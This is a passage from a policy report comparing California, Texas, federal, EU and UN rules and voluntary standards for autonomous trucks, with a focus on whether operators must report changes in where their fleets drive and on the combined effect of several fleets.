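The California DMV requires less reporting in some respects for deployment than for testing. Companies that deploy report mileage totals every quarter instead of every month, and the deployment rules don't require them to keep reporting hard braking. Before testing without a driver, a company must tell local authorities how many vehicles it will use, while the notice before deployment lists the roads, days and hours but not the number of vehicles. A company must also renew a testing permit every two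 years, with a new description of its safety case, but a deployment permit lasts until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up.

Both sets of rules require reports when a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a travel lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. A truck's stop on the shoulder to wait out a storm doesn't count. Most of the Waymo stops during San Francisco's power cut wouldn't count either, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

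The department's powers to act are much stronger. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the department can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which was the reported ground for its November order taking Waymo off the freeways. It can also demand information after an incident. The department therefore has good means of responding to a change in conditions, but it may learn of the change only after something has gone wrong.

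### The Teamsters' suit

These rules may not remain in force as written. On August 5, 2026, Teamsters California, which represents truck drivers among others, asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal them. Popa describes the case as procedural. The union argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks, and that it did not properly weigh the risk to other road users.

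The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, defended the rules when they came out, saying they "further demonstrate the state's commitment to public safety", according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. That statement doesn't address the union's procedural claims. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation".

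A win for the union could again bar heavy autonomous trucks from the state and remove the reporting duties, which are the most detailed of any American rules considered here. The petition doesn't depend on exposure, so that gap would remain even if the union lost.

### Texas

Texas, where most of the driverless trucks run, requires much less. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company to hold a state authorization before it carries goods commercially without a human driver. To get one, the company must state that its trucks can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, comply with federal law, and have a recording device, registration and insurance. It must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. The law defines ODD but doesn't require the company to file one, and it requires no test miles or safety case. According to Texas DMV's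 *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorization is free and doesn't expire.

The company must update its documents within 30 days of a material change. After a question from the city of Austin, the department specified that adding a vehicle counts as a material change. Texas therefore learns the size of each fleet but not where its vehicles drive.

Austin had also asked which data companies must report to cities, mentioning routes, operational design domain (ODD) limits and local fleet counts. Dallas wanted crash history. In *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the Texas DMV rejects both requests as outside its authority. Cities can't require the data themselves because state law forbids them to regulate automated vehicles. Torc, Lyft and two industry associations supported the rules.

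The state can restrict or suspend a truck that is not in "safe operational condition" if its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury. It must first give the company notice and a reasonable time to correct the problem, though it can suspend an authorization at once for an out-of-date document. This process suits a truck with a faulty sensor better than a fleet whose trucks all work as designed but now spend more time on difficult streets. Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a public complaint process for serious safety concerns, which opened in June 2026. Motorists can use it to report a dangerous maneuver, but they have no way to notice that a fleet is driving a different mix of roads.

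Texas does have one advantage in that it regulates whoever operates the trucks, and the operator usually has more say over where they go. California issues its permits to the technology's manufacturer. Once a carrier buys hundreds of trucks and runs its own dispatch, the company holding the California permit may not be the one that chooses the loads.

### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes in every state. Its current order took effect on June 16, 2025, according to a supporting statement by the Department of Transportation. They must report a crash if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of it and the results were serious enough. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists a death, a trip to hospital and an air bag deployment among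 the results that qualify.

These reports can reveal a shift only after it has caused crashes, which should be rare while fleets are small. They also leave out mileage.

In 2026 NHTSA proposed to extend the reporting in modified form and took comments until June 25. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work. California requires companies to keep sending it the reports specified in the June 2025 version of the order, even if NHTSA rescinds the order.

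### Europe and the United Nations

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for fully automated vehicles. It lists hub-to-hub transport as a use case, defined as carrying people or goods on a predefined route with fixed start and end points. An operator that moved the end of the route to a customer's dock would therefore probably need to involve the authority, even if the new streets resembled the old ones. As adopted, the regulation allowed approval only for vehicles produced in small series, and national authorities still decide where the vehicles may operate.

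The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service and report to the approval authority. Its regular reports must address whether safety in service matches what the authority assessed before approval. This requirement addresses the problem more directly than any of the American rules, because a changed mix of roads can create such a mismatch. But the duty depends on safety results, so if the trucks drive eight times as much on local streets and have no incidents yet, the manufacturer may find nothing to report.

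The United Nations has been preparing a global regulation along similar lines, with a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service. A working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. UN regulations bind only countries that have joined the underlying agreement and apply the regulation in question. The United States has not joined, so the regulation would not by itself change the rules for trucks in Texas.

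### The voluntary standards

Technical standards deal more directly with assumptions that stop being true. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, calls for developers to attach safety performance indicators to their safety cases. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. Suppose a safety case assumes that local streets make up at most 2 percent of miles. The developer measures the share every week. If it reaches 2.1 percent, the developer must treat the claim as false and work out the consequences, even if no truck has crashed.

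An operator that used UL 4600 this way would notice the move from hubs to docks almost immediately. But the developer largely chooses its own indicators, and a developer that never wrote down an assumption about local streets would have nothing to measure.

ISO 34503 gives companies a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). A developer can use it to state that a truck may drive in moderate rain on a divided highway. The description covers which conditions the domain contains, but needn't include how many miles are driven in each.

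ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. It also covers field monitoring and control of changes after the vehicle is released. It is a technical specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard needs.

No American law discussed here requires a company to follow any of the three standards by name. California gives them some indirect force, since the safety case must address each area "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices" and the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it. A company that ignored UL 4600 would at least need to be ready to explain why. Even a company that follows all three can find that an assumption no longer holds and not tell a regulator, because the standards govern its engineering and don't require it to report.

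### Should operators have to report exposure?

Regulators can't see a shift in exposure without data from the companies running the trucks. Traffic counts don't identify driverless trucks, and crash reports arrive too late. Each company already logs where and when its trucks drive. If a regulator asked for miles driven on four types of road, split by day or night and wet or dry conditions, each company would send 16 numbers a quarter. Those numbers would be enough to convert the hard-braking reports into rates per mile for each type of road.

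Companies can fairly object that detailed mileage reports would reveal confidential business information. If an operator reports 36,000 miles in a quarter on a customer's 12-mile access road, a competitor could work out that the trucks made 3,000 one-way trips. Reporting by broad category would hide most of this, because a county's total for local streets combines miles driven for many customers, but a company with only one customer in a county would still be exposed. California already lets companies mark trade secrets in what they submit, so a regulator could see the full figures while the public sees only totals.

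The burden of reporting a change in exposure depends on what the report triggers. A duty to report is much easier to defend than an automatic duty to test again, because exposure changes with every harvest, holiday season and new contract. If each change required 250,000 test miles, a fleet might never stop testing. Companies would also hesitate to make changes that improve safety, such as moving trucks to an easier road.

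A middle course would use the re-averaging described earlier. The company's safety case would state an incident rate for each condition and a limit for the average, say 0.8 incidents per million miles. Each quarter, the regulator would recalculate the average using each condition's new share of miles. The move from hubs to docks raises the average from 0.62 to 0.92, so the company would have to explain why the trucks are still safe enough or produce new evidence. A shift toward the open highway would lower the average and require no action. This method can't detect a changed rate within a condition, so the regulator would still need reports of events such as hard braking.

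The scheme would give companies a reason to draw their categories broadly. An operator that counts both quiet frontage roads and crowded loading streets as "local" can move from one to the other without changing its figures. The regulator would therefore have to set the categories itself, and ISO 34503 would be a sensible starting point. The regulator should also expect to revise them, because it may not learn which differences matter until the fleets have grown.

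### Several fleets on one highway

Reports from each company would still leave out the combined effect of their fleets. In the earlier example of a storm between Dallas and Houston, the affected stretch has ten free parking spaces. On the same schedule as before, a company with 100 trucks has about eight of them in the storm, so it can truthfully state in its safety case that all of them have room to park. If three companies each have 100 trucks, about 25 trucks are in the storm and about 15 have nowhere to park. Each safety case is correct for its own fleet, but all three count the same ten spaces.

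Cut-ins and ruts can add up across fleets in the same way, but none of the rules discussed here makes anyone responsible for the total. California issues permits and imposes restrictions one manufacturer at a time. Its report on stuck vehicles covers whether several of them blocked a lane within 50 meters of each other, but only if they belong to "the same manufacturer", so two companies' trucks stuck side by side would appear as unrelated events. NHTSA collects crash reports from each company, the European Union approves each type of vehicle separately, and UL 4600 concerns one developer's product.

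The California DMV is best placed to do this job because it receives every company's reports and can limit the number of vehicles in an area. It would need a rule requiring it to add the fleets together and decide who must give way. Its current powers mostly apply when a particular company has done something wrong or poses a risk, and neither applies to any single company in the storm example.

The obstacle in Texas is partly legal, because the Texas Legislature forbids state agencies to discriminate against automated vehicles relative to other vehicles "or with respect to road usage". A cap on driverless trucks on Interstate 45, or an order requiring only driverless trucks to vary their lane position, could conflict with that law. A rule for all trucks, such as a requirement to book a parking space before driving into a forecast storm, might be easier to defend in court but would burden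 thousands of human drivers.

Texas DMV's *Adoption of Revision to Subchapter D. Advisory Committees* (2026) at least creates a place to discuss the problem, a committee that advises the department on regulating automated vehicles. The committee can recommend counting the trucks on each corridor, but the department would probably need new authority from the legislature to require companies to report where they drive.
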